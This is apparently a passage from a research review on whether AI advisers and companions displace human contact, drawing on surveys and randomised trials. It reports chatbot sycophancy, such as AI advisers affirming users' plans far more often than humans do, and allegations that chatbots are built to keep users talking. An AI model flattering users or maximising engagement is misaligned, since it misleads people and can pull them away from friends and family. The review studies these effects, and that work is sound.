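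Flattery both attracts people and puts them off. In the Elon survey, 55% of companion users said that AI validated their feelings, while 35% complained that it sometimes agreed with them too much. Anthropic measured sycophancy in its own model, Claude, by using a program to check whether it was willing to push back and speak frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). There is no matching figure for human friends, who also take sides.

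AI companies have a commercial interest in people coming back. A subscriber who talks to an assistant every night is less likely to cancel, and someone who visits more often can see more advertisements. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) linked personal use to advertising after OpenAI released figures showing that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. More than a quarter of companion users in the Elon survey said their chatbot sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking. Families of people who came to harm after long conversations allege in lawsuits that companies designed their chatbots to be compelling or addictive. OpenAI and Google have denied responsibility in court.

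Customers also put pressure on companies. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play. Pang and colleagues recount that users grieved as if they had lost a human partner, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotline numbers. The backlash helped restore the feature for existing users. A company that tries to make its companion less absorbing may therefore face objections from its most attached customers.

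### How separate choices add up

Kulveit and colleagues see AI as increasing the supply of scarce social resources. Attention is one example. Being listened to for an hour has always taken an hour of someone else's time, so most people get less attention than they would like. AI removes that limit. When something scarce becomes plentiful and easy to get, people use more of it, and they are usually better off.

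Kulveit and colleagues also point to network effects, in which one person's choice changes what is worth choosing for others. The telephone is the textbook case, since each new subscriber made it more useful to everyone who already had one. With AI, people could affect one another by becoming less available. In the invented case, the woman stops ringing her friend about work, so the friend has fewer chances to bring up her own troubles. When the friend's mother falls ill, she feels awkward ringing after four months of silence and asks an assistant instead. The friend's brother would have heard about it from her, but he finds out late and learns that she is managing. The next time he has a problem, he doesn't think of ringing her.

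Everyone in this story acted reasonably, and none of them wanted the family and its friends to stop talking. Economists call this kind of side effect, a harm to people who had no part in the decision, an externality. The woman compared the assistant with the phone call by what each would do for her that evening. She could hardly have taken into account her friend's lost chance to talk, because neither of them knew it was coming.

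Skills might decline in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills that they think machines will replace, which speeds up the replacement. They were writing about work, but a teenager whose friends all confide in chatbots also gets less practice at comforting people.

Many people suspect that the overall effect is bad. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* summarises a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse. Even among the companion users in the Elon survey, most expected AI to bring more isolation and loneliness, although 77% said that talking to it often or sometimes made them feel better. This could be because people are caught in a collective action problem,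 or because they simply believe, as people often do about new technology, that AI is bad for everybody else.

### A toy model of the feedback

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. It is an illustration and not a forecast, and the numbers are invented. Take all the occasions on which people in some group want advice or company, and let *s* be the share of those requests that goes to AI. Then:

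next period's *s* = *s*₀ + *b* × this period's *s*

Here *s*₀ is the share that would go to AI even if nobody else used it, because of the attractions already described. The number *b* measures how far other people's AI use makes them less available. If *b* is 0.5, a rise of ten percentage points in AI's share this period adds five points next period, because some people who would have asked a friend can no longer find one free. Suppose that nobody uses AI at first and *s*₀ is 0.2:

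| Period | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 35% | 49% |
| 5 | 39% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| In the long run | 40% | 100% |

Once the share stops changing, *s* = *s*₀ + *b* × *s*, so the long-run share is *s* = *s*₀ / (1 − *b*). With *b* at 0.5, the feedback doubles the original 20% to 40%, and with *b* at 0.8 it multiplies it by five, to 100%. AI is equally attractive to both groups, and they look identical in the first period, so an observer at that point could not tell which group's members would eventually stop talking to each other.

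AI's final share rises faster as *b* increases. Moving *b* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share from 40% to 50%, while moving *b* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises it from 67% to 100%. Better products also make a high *b* more dangerous because they raise *s*₀. If *s*₀ rises to 0.3, a *b* of 0.7 is enough to take AI's share to 100%.

Nobody has measured *b*, and it need not be large. A value of 0.8 would mean that every ten requests diverted to AI in one period pushed another eight towards it in the next, which seems too large an effect for a few missed phone calls. *b* could even be negative, because AI advice may make its users easier to talk to, if the advice works. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and one had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. With *s*₀ at 0.2 and *b* at −0.2, AI's share would settle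 at about 17%, compared with the 20% it would get from its attractions alone.

The value of *b* would also vary between groups. It might be high in a school year group whose members all get the same app in the same month, and close to zero for a widower whose friends have never used one. Even large surveys of separate individuals can't measure it, so researchers would have to follow whole circles of friends and see whether the people who don't use AI find the others harder to reach.

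The model may also understate how hard the change is to undo. If *b* is 0.8 and *s*₀ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, perhaps because people tire of flattery, AI's share eventually falls from 100% to 50%. The equation leaves out anything that would make the loss lasting, such as friendships that nobody can revive.

### Needs that nobody was meeting

AI's share of requests for advice and company can rise without people turning to each other less. Suppose someone takes ten problems a month to friends, then starts asking a chatbot about ten more that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Half of their requests now go to AI, but their friends hear as much as before. If most personal use of AI is like this, the figures on prevalence show how much advice and company people had been going without, and there is little feedback to worry about.

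Some users' accounts give this view some support. One respondent in the Elon survey lived "a very isolated life" because of poor health and relied on AI for company, and another enjoyed chatting with it because they had no friends. A third wrote to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over sex, which they never discussed with friends. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that chatbots appeal to people partly because they are not human, as many people don't get along with others. According to the same article, Americans already report fewer close friends than earlier generations did. In the Gallup survey, 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of the 33% who had used AI as a companion must also have had a close friend.

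An unmet need might still have led someone to seek out other people. People keep a secret for months and then tell someone, often because they can't bear it any longer. A chatbot that makes the secret bearable may delay or prevent that conversation. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it also prompts people to meet others, for example by joining a choir. Gallup's researchers found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, but said their data could not show whether AI supplements human relationships or substitutes for them.

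People also disagree about what it means to meet such a need. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on a popular interview podcast. Disagreements about extinction and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values and definitions played a distinctly larger part in disagreements about human relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that such reductions happen, but doubted that feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner is the benefit people were looking for.

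Optimists and pessimists on this subject often did not contradict each other. An AI companion, for instance, can be a relief to someone who is housebound and also draw someone else away from a sister who would have answered the phone. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists' conclusions with pessimists' and found a conflict in only 26% of the pairs, compared with 82% of the pairs about extinction.

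Most young Europeans still have someone they can talk to about personal matters. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) covers a poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of whom had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. 51% said they found it easy to talk to a chatbot about such things, compared with 49% for health professionals and 37% for psychologists. The figures were higher for friends (68%) and parents (61%), according to Insurance Journal's version of the story (2026).

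## Whether people prefer AI advisers to human ones

People could prefer an AI adviser in four senses. They might rate its advice more highly, feel more comfortable asking it, choose it when a person is also available, or act on its advice. The woman in the invented case might think the assistant gives better advice about her marriage than her sister does, and still ring her sister first. Or she might ask the assistant every night because it is always available, and then do what her sister says.

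The sister's influence depends mostly on whether people choose to ask her for advice and then act on it. If nobody rings her, the quality of her advice makes little difference. But researchers have mostly measured how people rate advice, which takes only a questionnaire.

### Rating the advice

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured ratings and behaviour. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they had.

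People judged the AI more rational (*d* = 0.98) and more trustworthy (0.92) than human advisers, and its advice more convincing (0.91). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A *d* of 0.92 means the average person with an AI adviser trusted it more than about 82% of people with human advisers trusted theirs.

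The AI advisers wrote about 525 words on average, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for their recommendations. They were also more sycophantic. In transcripts classified by a program, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person meant to do, compared with 47% of the human ones. Hardly any adviser of either kind openly challenged the plan. People who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative, whether human or AI.

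Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed their adviser was human, which could have distorted the comparison. But when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did believe it, the AI still scored higher in the main ratings.

AI has also done well in ratings of written advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that people rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice for overall quality. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the same source again.

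However, these studies did not compare AI with very strong human advisers. Maier and colleagues' advisers were strangers doing a paid online task, with no reason to care how the decision turned out. Readers have at least preferred a popular Reddit reply to other replies, but its writer has never met the person asking. None of these advisers knew the person's history as a sister would, for example that a husband had promised to change twice before.

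People can prefer human advice to AI advice when the human advice sounds expert. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They thought it safer, better suited to the person's situation and less likely to mislead a beginner, and they were more willing to trust and rely on it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 47% of participants ranked expert-style advice first, compared with 29% for advice in the style of an online community and 24% for the AI's advice.

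In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, the expert's lead over AI was just as large when the advice carried no label, so people were responding to the text and not to who had written it. The expert's biggest advantage was in readability (*d* = 0.47), and developers could probably make AI advice easier to read.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of research on emotional support, reports that people rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, but rate any message lower if they think an AI wrote it. Distrust of machines predates chatbots, and *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people trusted an algorithm less than a human in 77% of tasks. That figure describes attitudes to algorithms in general, and people who use an AI assistant every day may feel differently.

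### Feeling comfortable asking

Talking with a chatbot for five days may change where people feel comfortable seeking advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Before and after the five days, they rated how comfortable they would be asking various sources for advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend (*d* = 0.62), an expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26).

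These figures adjust for how comfortable people were with each source beforehand, so they differ from the raw gaps between the final scores. Roughly, someone who began the week equally comfortable with a chatbot and a friend would have ended it clearly more comfortable with the chatbot.

The researchers tested three versions of the chatbot. The plain version had no information about the user and retained nothing from earlier conversations. The memory version received summaries of earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled in before the study. People who used the plain or memory version became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who used the survey version did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The difference between the survey and plain versions was statistically clear for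 experts, but only borderline for friends. Neither form of personalisation made people more comfortable asking the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of personal data seems like a machine, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so is easier to use in place of one. This doesn't explain why the plain version, which remembered nothing, was also associated with less comfort in asking people. The survey version may have had some unidentified protective effect, or the difference may be partly chance.

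The study also had no comparison group without AI. The daily topics included strained relationships and personal boundaries, and thinking about those for five days might make people warier of their friends even if they only wrote in a diary. In the poll of young Europeans, by contrast, more people found it easy to talk about personal matters with friends than with a chatbot.

### What flattery adds

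*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment with 1,364 people. Some had twelve conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while others had no chatbot. The suggested topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

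Each week the participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19), though people were still slightly more inclined to ask friends and family. This comparison between two chatbots measures the effect of sycophancy, not whether using AI for advice draws people away from their friends.

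Feeling understood statistically accounted for about 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good after them for 34%. The researchers calculated these shares separately and they overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Feeling more certain about what to do did not explain the effect. These explanations are less well supported than the 0.37-point result, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not assign them to feel understood.

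The flattery also affected how people saw talking to other humans. In a separate experiment, 592 people each discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After the sycophantic version, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, but the second could plausibly reduce the influence of friends and family, because a woman who feels she has talked enough about her marriage has less reason to call her sister.

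Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic one. The lower satisfaction was linked to the smaller gap and not simply to how well people felt the AI understood them, which suggests that they had begun to compare their friends with it.

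Ibrahim and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against the person they were complaining about. In a test with 1,099 more people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame that person more.

### Choosing whom to ask

People often choose flattery when they can compare chatbots directly. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions of the chatbot without knowing which was which. With no human among the options, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

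People don't always want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, chosen 40% of the time, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. For example, it might tell someone who puts friends first to skip a friend's birthday party, because wearing yourself out is bad for the friendship. People may want an adviser that shares their values, even if it disagrees with their plan. The dilemmas were invented, though, and disagreement is easier to welcome when it isn't about your own life.

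People have tended to choose human advisers over AI ones when offered both. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, studied advice about three games played for small sums of money. In one game, two players each choose blue or yellow. Yellow always pays 50 tokens. Blue pays 100 if both players choose it and nothing if only one does, so it is the better choice only for a player who trusts the other to choose it too. Players preferred human advice to a chatbot's and were more willing to pay for it.

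The preference for human advice was reasonable in this case. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), the human adviser had just played the same game, which is useful experience when the outcome depends on what other people do. The instructions also give GPT-4 and Google Bard as examples of chatbots, so the players were judging AI that is now well out of date.

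People's ratings and choices differ most clearly in emotional support, where they rate AI higher but more often choose humans. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a sympathetic message came from a human or an AI, and they picked humans 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that people will also wait a substantial time for a human reply when they could have an AI reply immediately.

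### Acting on the advice

Although the AI got much better ratings, it did not change what Maier and colleagues' participants did with their money. People advised by the AI gave £25.80 on average, those advised by a person gave £28.30 and those with no adviser gave £30.40, but these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether people admire AI advice and then ignore it, because the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising. An adviser that mostly goes along with people's plans can win their trust without changing what they do.

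In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI or human adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. They ended up agreeing with an AI in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. The gap was wider when the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record: 83% came to agree with an AI and 50% with a human.

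The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human, so the result shows that the AI was more persuasive, but not that people wanted to follow an AI. The human advisers also had a harder job, since about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer.

People do discount an AI's advice after seeing it fail. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had been right every time then persuaded 67% of them on the final question, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong every time. Without those corrections, people trusted the bad adviser about as much as the good one. People rarely get such corrections for personal advice. Someone who stays in a marriage on an assistant's advice, for example, will never find out how leaving would have gone.

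The best evidence on personal advice is a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). About 2,300 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. The figure was 62% even for the most serious problems.

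But in the comparison group, where people had only chatted to the AI about their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. "Following advice" may therefore include things as minor as trying a recipe, or things people would have done anyway. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a better measure of what the personal conversations added. Luettgau and colleagues had no group with a human adviser, so the study doesn't show whether people would have followed a friend's advice more often.

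People may follow an AI's advice simply because it is advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people facing a moral dilemma followed a chatbot's advice as readily when it gave no reasons as when it did. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suspect that any advice lets people escape a dilemma with little effort, and that chatbots matter because they make advice so easy to get.

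People are more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to take its advice. Park and colleagues asked participants which of the three AI advisers, if any, they would use for tasks such as answering an apology or dividing a donation between charities. When the AI would only advise, 12% of answers rejected all three, compared with 38% when it would carry out the task. For drafting messages to friends, 27% rejected all three. So even people who are happy to ask an AI for advice may want to make the final decision themselves.

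### How far comfort predicts behaviour

The table shows which adviser people preferred in the studies that compared AI with humans. A dash means that the study did not measure that kind of preference, or that its published results are not enough to determine it.

| Study | Rated higher | Comfort or inclination to ask | Chosen | More effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | AI | – | – | No clear difference |
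| Festor and colleagues | AI | – | – | – |
| *When AI Gives Advice* | AI | AI | – | – |
| *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* | Human expert | Human expert | – | – |
| *Trustworthy FinAInce* | Human expert | – | – | – |
| Akbulut and colleagues | – | AI | – | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | – | Close friends and family, narrowly | – | – |
| Wenger and colleagues | AI | – | Human | – |
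| Babin and Chauhan | – | – | Human | Human |
| Jones and colleagues | – | – | – | AI |

None of these studies tracked whom people asked for advice after the experiment ended. The evidence linking comfort to behaviour is therefore indirect, and it suggests that the link is weak. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated AI's messages higher but still chose a human more often. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported a greater shift towards it for advice, but spent as much time with other people as before.

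Comfort is probably a better predictor of whom people ask when the question is embarrassing. Fear of being judged may stop someone from asking a friend, and a chatbot removes that fear. For a question about a pension, comfort may matter much less than who seems to know the answer.

Questions about comfort also don't measure how inconvenient it is to ask a person for advice. In most experiments the human adviser is already waiting, whereas in ordinary life a friend may be at work, asleep or tired of the subject. If people choose a human only about 60% of the time when both are equally easy to reach, a fairly small inconvenience could lead many of them to choose AI. But the finding that people will wait for a human reply suggests that some would accept the inconvenience.

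The evidence so far doesn't show that people generally prefer AI advisers. People often rate AI's advice above a stranger's, and may become more comfortable asking for it with practice, but they have tended to choose humans when offered both. AI advisers could still gain influence without a general preference for them, because people may ask whichever adviser is easiest to reach. The woman in the invented case could have turned to the assistant late at night while still preferring her sister's advice.

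## Whether using AI displaces contact with other people

Displacement is AI use that takes the place of contact with people. For example, when a woman talks to an assistant late at night, her sister misses a phone call if the woman would otherwise have rung her, but loses nothing if the woman would have watched television. Measuring displacement therefore means working out what people would have done without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can take AI away from some people, or give it to others, and see whose social lives change.

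AI use could relate to human contact in four ways, and more than one could be true of the same person:

- Replacement: people see less of each other because of AI. Someone may ask a chatbot instead of a friend, or AI may take over a task that used to bring people together, such as choosing a sofa.
- Addition: AI leads to more contact, for example by helping someone prepare for a conversation they have been avoiding.
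- Freed time: AI gets work done faster, and people spend some of the hours they save with friends.
- Selection: AI leaves contact unchanged, but people who already lack company are more likely to use it.

Each makes different predictions:

| | People who give up AI | People who take it up | Heavy users compared with light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | See others more | See others less | See others less |
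| Addition | See others less | See others more | See others more |
| Freed time | Work longer, see others less | Work less, see others more | See others more |
| Selection | No change | No change | See others less, and did before they used AI |

A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether AI replaces contact with other people or whether people with less contact use AI more, because heavy users would see less of other people in either case. Long-term trends are not much better evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% in all. This decline came before ChatGPT, so a further fall since 2019 would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

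### Taking the assistant away

The most direct test so far is Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. The one-day group served as the comparison. Because its members had also agreed to abstain, the two groups' expectations were more alike than if one had carried on as normal. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

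Compared with the one-day group, people who abstained for 14 days became less lonely (β = −0.10), had more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and reported more support from other people (β = 0.10). Like *d*, β is measured in standard deviations, so a change of −0.10 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness, which most people would not notice in themselves. In daily reports, the 14-day group also described more social interactions than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the fortnight.

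People who gave up ChatGPT did not spend more time working. If it had been saving them hours that they then spent with friends, they should have worked longer and socialised less without it, so the result counts against the freed-time explanation. The result does not completely rule out that explanation, because the researchers measured hours and not output, and some people may have worked the same hours but got less done.

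The abstainers' emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change either. When the researchers asked them how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of their answers described little or no change, 41.5% an improvement, and 8.8% a mixed or negative change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or feeling more present in conversation (8.5%). Some of the displacement may therefore come from the time people spend looking at a screen, rather than from asking AI instead of other people.

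The change in loneliness may have depended more on the quality of people's contact than on the amount. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that greater satisfaction with social interactions after the first week accounted for about twice as much of the later fall in loneliness as extra time socialising did. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they could not randomly assign people to have satisfying conversations.

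When asked what they used ChatGPT for most often, 84.4% of these people said productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI can therefore displace contact with other people even among those who don't treat it as a friend. In the invented case, the first calls to stop were about an awkward email to a manager, years before the woman typed anything about her marriage.

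Two weeks after the experiment ended, people who had abstained from AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others (β = −0.16). They also said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference in use. The two weeks of abstaining may have been long enough to revive a few friendships. The people who answered this last survey, 442 of the original 625, may also not have been typical.

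There are other reasons for caution. About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the end of the main study, compared with 26% of the one-day group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. People knew whether they had given up AI, and some probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded the most attached users. Zhao and colleagues also chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study finds a much smaller effect that is only just statistically significant, the true effect is often smaller still.

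### Adding a daily conversation

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, split evenly between the two groups.

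The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. These last two results are the most relevant to displacement because they concern behaviour. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations with AI may prolong brooding and leave people "slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody, or have dinner" with someone.

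Taken with the American experiment, this is good evidence that AI use replaces contact with other people. People saw more of others if they gave up AI and less if they talked to it every day. Researchers assigned AI use at random in both experiments, so selection cannot explain either result.

But the trial had about 6,000 people in each group, so even a very small difference, of roughly 0.04 standard deviations, would be statistically significant. The comparison group also had no daily task, so some of the harm might have come from reflecting on personal matters every day for a month, with or without AI. And people who choose to talk to AI may do so when it is most useful to them, whereas these participants had to find something personal to discuss every day.

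*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Each of the nine combinations also had only about 109 people, too few to detect small differences.

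Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. These outcomes included more loneliness and less socialising, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used the chatbot, so people who were already lonely might have chosen to use it more.

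AI can also bring people together. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia and one of the researchers, thinks this was because they had worked out how to begin. An assistant that helps the woman decide what to say to her husband could lead to a conversation they would not otherwise have had, but one that lets her complain about him until she feels better might make that conversation less likely.

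### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

AI could take up time that people would have spent together without making them lonelier, if it eases loneliness as well as the contact it replaces. Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student who works with Dunn, led a trial that tested this with 296 students in their first term at university, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Every day for two weeks, some texted another, randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

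404 Media reports that over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among those who talked to a chatbot called Sam or wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal, but the chatbot did not reduce loneliness more than the journal did.

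The human partners had some advantages unrelated to texting. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that each pair had briefly met in person before they began. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or a party, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details when the trial ended. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so the results may not apply to someone who has nobody to text.

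Other experiments have been more favourable to AI. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it worked better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. AI companions also reduced loneliness over a week, seemingly because people felt heard. One participant, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, was initially unsure about talking to an AI for 15 minutes a day but came to find it "a rather pleasant routine".

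*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* offers two possible reasons why Li's chatbot did worse. The students with human partners had met them in person, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot with a good memory might have done better. The same paper cites a six-week study in which college students who used an AI companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than students without it. A companion designed to improve well-being may have different effects from one designed to keep people talking.

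### Following users for a year

The longest studies cover about 12 months, but none of them controlled who used AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far chatbots had become part of users' everyday lives, and how much users relied on them for companionship and confided in them.

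People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), as did people who used them for companionship (β = −0.14) or to confide in (β = −0.15). People who spent less time with others had lower well-being. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, even after allowing for how they had used them at first.

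Nearly 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had stopped using the website where the researchers had recruited them. Such attrition can bias the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In this study, intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusted the results accordingly, but they could not adjust for things they had not asked about. For example, people who made many new friends during the year might have had less time for paid surveys.

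A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Suppose a man loses his job, stops seeing his colleagues and then starts talking to a chatbot. In the second survey he would report heavy chatbot use and little company, just like someone who had started seeing his friends less because he was using a chatbot. Illness or a move to another city could produce the same pattern.

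The link from chatbot use through reduced contact to lower well-being is also very weak. Multiplying the two associations gives about −0.02, so a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The remaining association, which reduced contact does not explain, was −0.06, nearly three times as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being.

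Selection certainly plays some part. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. These users had lower well-being than others (β = −0.48). The figure shrank to −0.22 in an analysis that accounted for the size of people's social circles, but that analysis also left out how intensively they used chatbots.

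In the same survey, people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher well-being once the researchers controlled for companionship use. So the amount of use alone is a poor guide to well-being, and using chatbots for entertainment may be fairly harmless. But the categories overlap, since only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose while 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

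Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year to find out whether loneliness or using AI for companionship comes first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

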